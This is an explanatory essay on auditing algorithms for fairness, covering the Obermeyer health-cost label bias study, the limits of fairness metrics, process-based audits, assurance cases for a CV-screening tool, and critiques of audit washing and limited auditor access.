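The best-documented case of label bias comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors received a prompt to consider those above the 55th.

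The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients and linked them to insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The algorithm used the previous year's claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs. The manufacturer used cost as a stand-in for need, which was standard in the industry and seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more.

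At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Yet the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Patients with the same score differed in health because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder for Black patients to reach, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes may also have reduced the care they received.

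To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a corrected list. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation relied on patients' recorded conditions, which a working model would have to predict in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three new models, identical except for the label, and examined the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

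| Label the model predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The doctors who reviewed the scores had a much smaller effect. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked people at random within each risk band.

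An auditor who relied on the cost label would have missed all of this, since the scores were close to calibrated to cost. Error rates based on cost can fail in the same way. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups are seriously ill, but 40 of those in the second group have low costs because they can't get appointments. A model that predicted high costs perfectly would have no errors in either group when measured against cost, but it would overlook those 40 people.

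Comparing selection rates, which requires no label, would not have helped either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital's records and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The four-fifths rule would have indicated no adverse impact against them. But they were sicker on average and should have qualified even more often.

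### Better labels and several outcomes

Defenders of metrics can point out that Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with a metric, by checking the calibration of the same scores against health instead of cost. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A fairly simple repair, a trial label that combined health with cost, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

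This works where somebody has recorded a better outcome. Hospitals had laboratory results, but courts have no complete record of crimes to compare with arrests. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, because the racial pattern in those arrests is close to the one in victims' reports, whereas drug arrests are more distorted. In lending, the label can be exactly the event the bank cares about, a missed payment. Hiring is harder. Managers' ratings may reflect their prejudices, and although a vendor could compare the ratings with sales figures, work samples and how long people stay, most of these outcomes exist only for people the employer hired.

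Measuring several outcomes helps only if the measures have different flaws. Jacobs and Wallach note that COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that also use arrests to represent crime, and that this agreement would give a false sense of security. In hiring, a manager who underrates women may also give them fewer promotions and worse sales territories, so ratings, promotions and sales figures could all understate women's ability.

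The damage from a bad label also depends on the other features in the data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that, in experiments on research datasets with different amounts of label bias, unfairness increased most where the other features strongly predicted people's group. In two datasets where they predicted it weakly, including the COMPAS data, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test for whether an algorithm is predicting a different construct from the intended one. If an algorithm fails the test, its developers should reconsider what they trained it to predict, even if it does well on fairness metrics.

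### The five abstraction traps

Even a model with a good label is only one part of a decision. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers make an "abstraction error" when they treat fairness as a property of software. They describe five forms of this error, which they call traps.

The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that produces the decision. A vendor might promise that racial disparity will stay below some limit if courts use its recommended thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But judges, like recruiters, follow such tools inconsistently, so the promise may not describe what happens to defendants. An auditor can partly address this by also counting final decisions, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the patients whom doctors enrolled.

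The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool to a setting its designers did not have in mind. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a pretrial tool developed on a sample of 452 defendants in Ohio and later adopted by courts across the country. Measuring its errors again in each new place would show whether its predictions still hold, but not whether people there have the same idea of fairness, which Selbst and colleagues say can differ even between neighbouring courts.

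The formalism trap is to mistake a formula for the whole concept. Computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a mathematical definition of disparate impact, although in law the ratio is only a first step. The law can also treat identical outcomes differently depending on the reason for them. An employer may not fire a worker because of her race but may be free to fire her for another reason. Mathematics also cannot decide which errors matter most, because that depends on how the decision affects people.

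The ripple effect trap is the failure to consider how a new technology changes the organization that adopts it. When two hospitals introduced CT scanners, radiologists and technicians struggled over who could operate the machines and interpret the results. In sentencing, a risk score measures only how dangerous a person may be, so judges who see it may give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score. Auditors could detect such a shift by comparing sentences before and after a court adopts the score, but not by testing the model beforehand.

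The solutionism trap is to assume that the best answer involves technology. Courts use risk tools to predict which defendants will miss a hearing, and Selbst and colleagues ask whether missing court is largely a sign of poverty. If it is, paying for transport might achieve more than a better prediction. A fairness metric compares two groups under the same tool, so it can't show whether an alternative to the tool would work better. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend randomized trials, where possible, of what a tool does to people's lives. They add that an imperfect algorithm may still be better than the people it would replace, who have biases of their own.

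### Alarms instead of verdicts

A more modest defence of metrics is that a gap should only start an inquiry, as it does under the EEOC guidelines. This answers much of the decision-theoretic argument. The gap between 31% and 13% in the welfare example is worth investigating, and an investigator who looked at the scores would find a single threshold.

Statistical tests can help detect discrimination. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine two older tests that can each mislead when used alone. A benchmark test compares how often decision-makers select each group, but it can mislead if it omits a legitimate reason for the difference. An outcome test compares results among the people selected, but it suffers from infra-marginality. The combined test indicates discrimination only when both tests indicate it against the same group.

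In the welfare example, the agency investigates 50% of group A and 25% of group B, which suggests harsher treatment of A. But 60% of investigations find an overpayment in both groups, so the second test does not suggest this. If the agency also investigated 50 low-risk people in group A, it would investigate 75% of the group and find overpayments in only 43% of those investigations. Both tests would then correctly indicate that group A faced a lower threshold.

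The combined test is valid only if stronger evidence indicates higher risk in the same way for both groups. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which adapts the test to decisions about accepting research papers, adds that failing to find discrimination is not evidence of equal treatment. Ferrara proposes a related check for rankings, which removes the influence of the task-relevant features an auditor can see and then tests whether people's group is still associated with their position. With both methods, someone must still judge whether the outcomes and features are legitimate. If the agency's investigators record doubtful cases as overpayments more often in group A, the outcome test will make excessive investigation of that group look justified.

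These methods also require data on which group each person belongs to. Many people hesitate to disclose their ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, sometimes because disclosure has harmed them or people like them. Guessing these characteristics from names or photographs introduces errors, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that it can also cause harm. Auditors tend to compare only the groups and outcomes that someone has already raised as a concern.

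Treating metrics as alarms therefore helps more with false alarms than with missed problems. In the hospital data, neither the selection rates nor the comparison with costs would have prompted anyone to investigate bias against Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues were able to find and explain the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the label it predicted and the patients' later health records. Outside researchers rarely get all of these for a commercial system.

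## The case for auditing how a system is built and run

Much of what could explain a poor result on a fairness metric is in project plans, test reports and emails that outsiders never see. Supporters of process-based auditing want companies to keep these records in good order and show them to an auditor, preferably before anyone uses the system. They think a fairness claim needs a documented argument, with metrics as one kind of evidence.

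In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why a metric isn't enough by itself. First, it doesn't settle who should have a say in defining fairness or show how the system affects other people, such as the staff who work with it. Second, developers tend to compute metrics shortly before or after release. By then they have chosen what the system predicts and which data it learns from, so they end up correcting the effects of an earlier mistake instead of the mistake itself.

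A metric can also look good because the system doesn't work. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested eight widely used AI platforms on fictitious CVs. Several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. Suppose the screening tool in the two-group example picked 44% of applicants at random. It would select 440 people from each group, for an impact ratio of 1.00. It would also satisfy equalized odds, because 44% of the qualified applicants and 44% of the unqualified ones would pass in both groups. But only 352 of the 880 selected would be qualified, compared with 640 under the original tool. An auditor who asked for evidence that the score predicts job performance would find none.

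### The five stages of an internal audit

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) describe how a company can audit its own systems before release. The group, most of whom worked at Google, borrowed from industries that have long had to document their work, such as aerospace and medical devices. US law, for example, requires makers of medical devices to keep a design history file, which records how they designed, tested and changed each product. The framework, SMACTR, is named after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection (gathering the documents produced along the way), testing and reflection. The group illustrates it with two invented projects, a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

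In the scoping stage, auditors look at what the system is for and whom it could affect, before they examine the system itself in detail. They start from the product team's requirements document and the company's stated principles, and they write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. Because developers often don't notice their own assumptions, the reviewers should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. For the child-abuse tool, reviewers would point out that a missed case could lead to a child's death and that a false alarm could break up a family. Reviewers can also identify a bad goal at this stage. In hiring, for example, they might object to a plan to predict which applicants will "fit in".

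Mapping shows how the parts of the system fit together and who is responsible for each. The auditors interview engineers, go through existing files, and draw up a list of the people involved and a diagram of the system. They do this because decisions that make sense to the separate teams that made them can still cause harm in combination. Suppose one team deletes CVs with employment gaps as incomplete, and another trains the model on the rest. Neither may realise that the training data includes few parents who took time off. At this stage the auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which they list the ways the system could fail and decide which failures to test first.

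Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, tried a similar method on two real recruitment processes, one at a machinery company and one at a public university. Analysts and staff went through each step, asked how it could treat people unfairly, and rated how serious and how likely each hazard was. They found hazards in up to 27% of a process's elements. The proposed remedies included independent review and group decisions. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the remedies were suitable, but warned that local conditions might get in the way. Because these results rest on participants' opinions, they show that the method finds problems staff recognise, but not that it makes hiring fairer.

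In the artifact collection stage, the auditors work through a checklist of documents the developers should already have. The most important are datasheets, which describe data, and model cards, which describe models. If a document is missing or its contents are scattered among several teams, the auditors can make the product team write it or write it themselves. A missing test report may mean that nobody ran the test. Existing documents may reveal a weakness in the data. For example, about 78% of the people in the celebrity photographs used for the hypothetical smile detector were 45 or younger, which is a reason to test the detector on older faces.

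During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the failures that worried them most. They might run the child-abuse tool on a range of invented families, varying details associated with race or poverty. With a CV-screening tool, they could submit the same CV under different names, or with and without a career break. They should also calculate fairness metrics at this stage. The auditors record the results and chart each risk by likelihood and severity to rank them.

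In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage and agree with the engineers on a plan to fix the problems they found. The company might retrain the smile detector on more varied photographs, and it might cancel the child-abuse tool. All the documents then go into an algorithmic design history file, with a summary report for management. If the company releases a system despite a known fault, the file should show who knew about it and what they decided.

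The framework doesn't specify how large a disparity is acceptable. Raji and colleagues point out that safety engineers usually define how much risk they will tolerate, and suggest that similar limits could be developed for ethical risks, but don't propose any. They also acknowledge that an internal audit can turn into reputation management. Both projects in the paper are imaginary, so they illustrate how such an audit would run but can't show that it prevents harm.

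### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru and others proposed datasheets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet should record how the data was collected, whether it relates to people, whether there was an ethical review, and what uses the data is suited to. Margaret Mitchell and others proposed model cards soon afterwards. A model card should cover the model's intended use, how developers built it, what they assumed, which data they tested it on, how it behaves for different demographic groups, and what might make it perform worse.

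The example tool's datasheet would record that the labels are managers' ratings after one year and that they exist only for people the employer hired. The model card would record that the vendor tested the tool on applicants for warehouse jobs. An auditor who then found the employer using it to choose office staff would know that the tests did not cover that use.

Vendors differ widely in how much of this evidence they have. Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the practices and public claims of 18 companies that sell hiring assessments, and found that the companies varied substantially in how they validated their products and how much attention they paid to adverse impact (cited in Galdón-Clavell, 2026, *Applied and Filtered*).

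Even a complete document may describe a choice without justifying it. Kaas and colleagues discuss a research system that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. Its developers started with about 476,000 patient records and used 42,000. They kept the 20 measurements that clinics recorded most often and filled many of the gaps with averages from other patients. They chose four types of model that were common in diabetes research, and they measured performance with their software's default settings, which give overall accuracy but don't compare groups of patients. All of this would fit on a model card. But if clinics test some groups of patients less often, filling the gaps with averages makes those patients look more typical than they are. Kaas and colleagues argue that somebody should have to defend these choices, though they don't call them unfair.

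### How banks validate models

US banks have had official guidance since 2011 on how to check the models they use for lending and other decisions. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the original letter, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which divides validation into three parts.

The review of conceptual soundness covers the model's design, including its assumptions, data and the judgments its developers made. For the screening tool, a validator would ask whether the vendor had tried any label other than managers' ratings. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened, such as whether people who scored 80 did the job better than those who scored 60. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still performs as expected when circumstances change. If the employer installs robots in the warehouse, for example, the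 job may need different skills from those the tool learned to detect.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get it fixed. A junior analyst who finds a problem but can't delay the release lacks that standing. A bank should validate a model it buys, even if the vendor withholds the code or data. An employer could apply the same principle to a hiring tool it bought by checking the vendor's evidence and tracking the tool's results on its own applicants.

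The guidance has several weaknesses as a template for fairness audits. It defines model risk as the possibility of adverse financial consequences, so unfair treatment counts only if it could cost the bank money. It is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of the law. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, so it contains no direct advice about a chatbot that reads applications.

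The regulators also withdrew older advice that dealt more closely with lending. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists the withdrawn documents in *Model Risk Management* (2026). They include a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, with an appendix on safety and legal compliance. The agencies said they planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

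### The criterion audit

Bank validation relies mainly on a company's own experts. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out a version for outside auditors, called a criterion audit. An independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of criteria, each taken from a law or a standard, and then publishes at least part of the result. The approach follows financial auditing, in which accountants give an opinion on a company's own statements. All six researchers work for BABL AI, a firm that sells these audits, so they know the practice firsthand and have a commercial interest in it.

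An auditor can test the system directly or check tests the company has run. Lam and colleagues based their procedure on the second method, partly because auditors who run a test themselves are not well placed to judge its quality. The auditor first learns how the system works, then asks for documents and forms a preliminary opinion on each criterion. The auditor then moves on to verification, which might involve reading official messages from the time or watching an employee repeat a calculation. The published report states whether the system met each criterion, and the system receives a certificate with the result.

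Lam and colleagues drew up 14 criteria for New York City's hiring law. Eight concern the impact ratios, three governance and three risk assessment. Several reveal choices that the ratio alone does not show. For example, the company must explain why it counted an interview or a job offer as the favourable outcome, and it must disclose every user-adjustable setting that affects the result. If an impact ratio is below 0.8, the company must explain why the group is at a disadvantage. It must also make someone with real influence over the product responsible for bias, a requirement based on the idea of effective challenge in the 2011 banking guidance.

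Auditors are meant to use what they find under each of the three groups of criteria when assessing the other two. Suppose an auditor reads in the company's risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact the candidates on the first page of results. That auditor should tell the one checking the impact ratios. If the company has counted everyone in the results as "selected", its ratio may be close to 1 even though most of the people on the first page come from one group, and nobody could discover this from the ratio alone.

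A criterion audit can't be better than its criteria, and auditors have few agreed standards to choose from. In 2024 Lam and colleagues wrote that the sets of criteria developed by independent bodies were not yet widely used. One of these was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, to give named staff responsibility for them, and to control the quality and origin of its data. IEEE 7003-2024, a standard specifically on bias from an engineers' association, calls for developers to maintain a "bias profile", a running record of who the system may affect, how well the data represent them, and how the developers dealt with the risks they identified. Neither standard sets a maximum gap between groups. A company can therefore meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a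 tool with an impact ratio of 0.6, as long as it has managed the risk in the way the standard requires.

### How an assurance case works

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a document exists, but still has to work out what the document proves. An assurance case explains this explicitly. Engineers first used the method to argue that systems such as aircraft or medical devices were acceptably safe, and researchers have since applied it to fairness. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes its three elements. A claim is a statement about the system, and is called an assumption if nobody has justified it. Evidence supports the claim, and an argument links the two.

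The argument connecting evidence to a claim is the easiest part to leave out. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives the example of a team that claims its model is fair because it trained the model under a fairness constraint, a rule that limits the difference between groups. The team's evidence is the result of that training, which supports the claim only if the constraint was reliable and appropriate for the purpose. This unstated assumption is called the warrant, and other people can dispute it once the team writes it down.

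Kaas and colleagues start from a broad claim, such as "the system is fair", and divide it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Different claims need different kinds of evidence. Meeting minutes may show who took part in the design, while a claim about error rates needs measurements. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can identify the step they disagree with.

### An assurance case for a CV-screening tool

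Suppose the employer in the running example claims, "Version 4 of the screening tool, used with a threshold of 60 to choose warehouse applicants for interview during 2025, did not disadvantage qualified applicants from group B relative to qualified applicants from group A." The assurance case could divide this claim into five parts.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Job relevance: the score predicts who will do the job well | A study of what the job involves; past recruits' scores compared with their later work | The tool scores irrelevant experience as highly as relevant experience, or gives the same CV different scores |
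| Data: the records and labels describe both groups equally well | A datasheet; managers' ratings compared with counts of orders packed and errors made | Managers give people from B lower ratings for the same work |
| Group outcomes: qualified people from B pass as often as those from A | True positive rates with confidence intervals; interviews with a random sample of people who scored below 60 | A gap above the limit the employer set beforehand, or too few cases to tell |
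| Human use: recruiters treat the tool's recommendations alike for both groups | A log of recommendations, final decisions and reasons | Recruiters overrule the tool more often to the disadvantage of B, or keep no log |
| Redress: rejected applicants can get a mistake corrected in time | The notice to applicants; complaints, response times and results for each group | Applicants don't know that a tool scored them, or the employer fills the jobs before it replies |

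An auditor can test the sub-claim about job relevance with CVs that plainly don't suit the job, as Webster did. A tool that gives a pastry chef and a forklift driver the same score for a warehouse job has failed, regardless of its impact ratio. Webster also describes how Rhea and colleagues audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality. The products' results changed substantially with details irrelevant to the job, such as the CV's file format. An employer could check for this by submitting the same CVs in two formats.

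The tool selected 80% of the qualified applicants in each group. With 500 qualified applicants in group A and 300 in group B, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in selection rates is about ±6 percentage points. If the employer had promised beforehand to keep the gap below 10 points, this evidence would support its claim, but it would need more data to support a promise of 5 points.

But this evidence also depends on "qualified" meaning the same thing in both groups. Suppose managers underrate people from group B, so that 60 of the 700 group B applicants recorded as unqualified could do the job well. If the tool selected 20% of them, as it did for other applicants with that label, it selected 12. It therefore selected 252 of the 360 capable applicants in group B, or 70%, while the figure for group A is still 80%. The original measurement was correct, but because of the fault in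 the data, it doesn't support the claim it was meant to support.

Recruiters can make the claim false even if the tool and the data are sound. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of qualified applicants from each group, and recruiters interview 90% of those recommended from A, 75% of those recommended from B, and nobody the tool rejects. A qualified applicant then has a 72% chance of an interview in A and a 60% chance in B. Kaas and colleagues raise a similar issue in medicine, asking whether a doctor should treat the system's prediction like the opinion of a junior or a senior colleague, and what happens to a doctor who disagrees with it. If the employer has never told its recruiters how much weight to give the score, each will probably decide for themselves.

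A good complaints procedure can reveal mistakes that the other evidence missed, such as a program that misreads foreign qualifications. Having a poor procedure doesn't show that the tool treated group B worse, though. The auditor should be cautious about a low number of complaints, because people rarely complain about a decision when they don't know how the employer made it.

Any of these findings would require the employer to withdraw or narrow its claim. If only the recruiters were at fault, the employer could still claim that the tool recommended qualified people from both groups equally often, but not that those people had an equal chance of an interview.

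### When a company follows every step

A company can complete every stage, fill in every document and still treat people unfairly. Amsterdam, for example, took unusual care over Smart Check, a model for detecting welfare fraud, but abandoned it after a pilot. In banking, the Federal Reserve likewise acknowledges that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness shows how a careful audit might miss a fault. Using costs was normal in the industry, so an auditor who only checked that the developers had documented their reasons for it would probably have approved it. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to ask whether equally sick Black and white patients had the same costs, and then measure it. Hazard analysis makes people more likely to ask such a question but doesn't guarantee that they will.

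*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares different kinds of evidence about AI systems. It argues that auditors should at least be able to submit inputs of their choice and observe the outputs, because nobody can doubt that the results come from the system. Other evidence is less conclusive. A memo can show that developers removed gender from the training data, but the model may still infer gender from a sports club or a first name. An auditor can check this by submitting pairs of CVs. Cen and Alur accept that such tests can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

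Supporters of process-based auditing can concede all this, since an assurance case with no evidence about group outcomes is incomplete by their own standard. They reply that when a documented system fails, people can trace the failure to its cause. If the example tool's impact ratio falls from 0.83 to 0.70 in June, an investigator with good records can check whether the vendor released a new version that month, whether someone raised the threshold, or whether a recruitment campaign changed who applied. If a new version caused the drop, the investigator can look up what changed in it, which tests it passed and who approved it. Without records, the employer knows the ratio fell but has to guess what to fix.

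An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, shows how missing records limit an investigation. The agency's analysts use a commercial platform called TalentClue to search for candidates and then draw up shortlists for employers. Galdón-Clavell examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 and found that women reached the shortlist for mid-salary jobs at 0.79 times the rate of men. The gap could have arisen when an analyst chose search terms, when the platform selected and ranked profiles, or when the analyst reviewed them. But the agency kept no record of the search terms, the candidates the platform left out, or the analysts' reasons, and TalentClue did not disclose to the agency or the auditors how its matching worked. The agency also did not systematically record what happened to people after they were shortlisted, so it couldn't tell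 whether the shortlists had included the right candidates.

The reply therefore holds only if people write the records honestly and at the time, and let investigators see them. The Barcelona case suggests that an employer should secure this access before it buys a tool, with a contract that requires the vendor to disclose how the matching works and to log each search. Tracing a fault also doesn't help the people it has already harmed unless the employer uses the same records to find them. If the tool's log includes every applicant's score and the version that produced it, the employer can run the June applications through a corrected version and offer interviews to the applicants it should have selected.

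## The case that audits legitimise harmful systems

Careful records and accurate metrics protect people only if somebody acts on them, and some critics doubt that companies usually do. They argue that an audit can make matters worse, because a company can point to it when people complain, whether or not it has fixed anything. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) calls this "audit washing", which means using an audit to look accountable without being so.

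*Fairness Audits as Theater*, an essay in the 2026 ICLR Blogposts, describes what a company gains by hiring a reputable auditor. The company can use the report in court as evidence that it took care, and tell customers that its system is fair. Regulators who see the report may decide not to investigate, and people who campaigned against the system may be too exhausted to ask for more. Both statistical and process-based audits could have these effects, since a thick file of test reports can reassure a regulator as much as a good impact ratio can.

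Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that the claim did not address how the company had obtained people's photographs, which had led to legal action in several places.

### When the company hires the auditor

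An audit of hiring tools shows how much control a client can have. HireVue, which sells tests for screening applicants, commissioned the consulting firm ORCAA to audit its early-career assessments. ORCAA read documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. According to *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024), HireVue defined the scope of the audit. It also made anyone who wanted to read the report sign a non-disclosure agreement, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the findings. HireVue later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission.

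The vendor pymetrics was more open. It let academics examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, and they published their methods and results in full. But pymetrics paid for the study and helped frame its questions, and several of its employees were co-authors. Other researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed the study as a third-party audit.

Neither case shows that the auditors got anything wrong. The evidence that payment affects findings, which Raji, Xu and colleagues review, comes from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners tend not to return to emissions-testing stations that fail their cars, which rewards lenient stations. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with companies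 they had inspected before.

Large accounting firms may bring similar habits to AI. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied both the audit rules in EU and UK laws on online platforms and the services that audit firms advertise. Forecasting rather than reporting on completed audits, they warn that standard procedures, subcontracting and tight deadlines could crowd out the more ambitious methods researchers have developed.

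### What happens to the findings

Even an honest auditor may be unable to get a problem fixed. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) surveyed 152 people who worked on or around AI audits, 56 of whom had carried one out. Of the 43 auditors who answered a question about what they lacked, 28 (65%) said that companies would not commit to fixing problems within a set time. About half lacked the power to require changes before release. Most auditors (80%) had at least once recommended changes that the company didn't make.

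Several interviewees said that companies avoid audits for legal reasons, since a company that finds discrimination may have to deal with it. Few audit findings reach the public. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for links to their work, seven supplied some documentation and only four supplied results. Many cited confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said that clients would refuse to hire an auditor who demanded disclosure.

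Birhane and colleagues asked which audits had led to change. They collected 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined the work of journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. Only some of the audits had visible consequences. Journalists' investigations had the most, and campaign groups were also effective, often by going to court. Academics rarely demanded specific changes in their studies. The researchers found little effect from consultants' audits, but much of that work is confidential, so they may have missed some improvements.

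They concluded that an auditor's goals, choice of target and way of communicating results mattered more than the audit's timing or the type of auditor. Auditors who named a company and told it what to change were more likely to get a response. A commissioned auditor can do this too, but only if the client agrees to a scope that might produce embarrassing findings.

### The people missing from the audit

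Audits for discrimination began as a joint effort between researchers and the people who faced it. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, describe how American civic groups in the 1940s and 1950s surveyed discrimination in their own communities, with training from researchers. Some then discussed the results with the businesses they had studied. Social scientists later moved towards sending employers fictitious CVs, which gave them larger samples and tighter control but excluded the community from the work.

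The newer method also covers less of what applicants go through. Of more than 100 such studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 recorded who got a job offer. The rest stopped at the interview invitation, although substantial further discrimination occurs after it. An applicant who had completed the whole process could have described the later stages to the researchers.

In the 2022 survey, 41% of auditors said involving the people most at risk was critical to their work, but only two linked to documentation showing they had done so. Leaving these people out affects which questions an auditor asks. A company that sells software to the police will consider what officers want from it, while residents may want to know whether the police should have it at all.

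### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors also depend on the company for access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. The table applies them to the CV-screening tool from earlier sections.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see the outputs | Submit one CV under two names |
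| Grey-box | Also see some internal information | See the probability behind each recommendation |
| White-box | Examine the whole model and retrain it | Check whether the model has learned to recognise applicants' gender |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, documents, training data and internal test results | Find out who chose managers' ratings as the label, and why |

Auditing a CV-screening tool by its outputs alone can mislead, because an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible CVs and the result depends on which ones. A vendor that knows the test can also adjust the tool to pass it. With white-box access, an auditor could try to work out applicants' gender from the model's internal calculations. If that proved impossible, it would be stronger evidence that the tool ignored gender than any set of test CVs could provide.

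Black-box access also hides how the parts of a system interact. If a filter deletes CVs with career breaks before the model scores the rest, the auditor sees only that those applicants were rejected. An auditor who could read the code would find the filter, and the vendor could then remove it instead of retraining a model that had not caused the rejections.

Documents and data don't show an auditor how the finished model behaves, because the same data can produce many different models. But Cen and Alur explain that the training procedure can reveal a questionable goal. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which unintentionally promoted content that made people angry. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the weights could have asked the company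 to justify them.

None of these levels guarantees access to records of real decisions, which an auditor needs to find out whether recruiters follow the tool equally often for each group. In the 2022 survey, 40% of auditors said they lacked access to a system's outputs or decisions. Among commissioned auditors, 58% reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, as did 50% of independent auditors, but no internal auditor did.

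The problem persists at the companies that build the most capable AI models, where outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or even basic documentation about how a model was trained (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that more data or computing power may make some audits possible when a company refuses further access. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), professional auditing standards allow only limited assurance from an auditor whose access falls below a certain minimum. A company could still advertise the audit without mentioning this limit, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what they could examine.

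Companies reasonably fear leaks. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors test a model through a remote connection that prevents copying, or in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. These measures would not help outsiders whom the company never invited. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements.

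### What the critics would do instead

Some proposed remedies would keep audits but change who controls them. Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. An oversight board could set standards, discipline auditors, and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues want the law to require companies to disclose the main results, so that they could no longer demand complete secrecy.

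Other proposals give more power to the people affected. In Missouri, legal-aid groups and researchers worked with home-care nurses, who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect the patients' care. The ICLR essay recommends that affected communities help write the documents that describe a system's purpose and limits. But participation doesn't guarantee influence. One head of internal audit told Costanza-Chock and colleagues about design sessions full of sticky notes that had never led to a change in a model.

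The essay also calls for rights that don't depend on an auditor finding anything. People should know when a system helps make a decision about them, understand the reasons, and be able to challenge the result before someone with authority to overturn it. If the screening tool misread a foreign qualification, the applicant could then get an interview without proving that the tool treated a whole group unfairly. As with any complaints procedure, though, these rights help only people who notice the mistake and have time to contest it.

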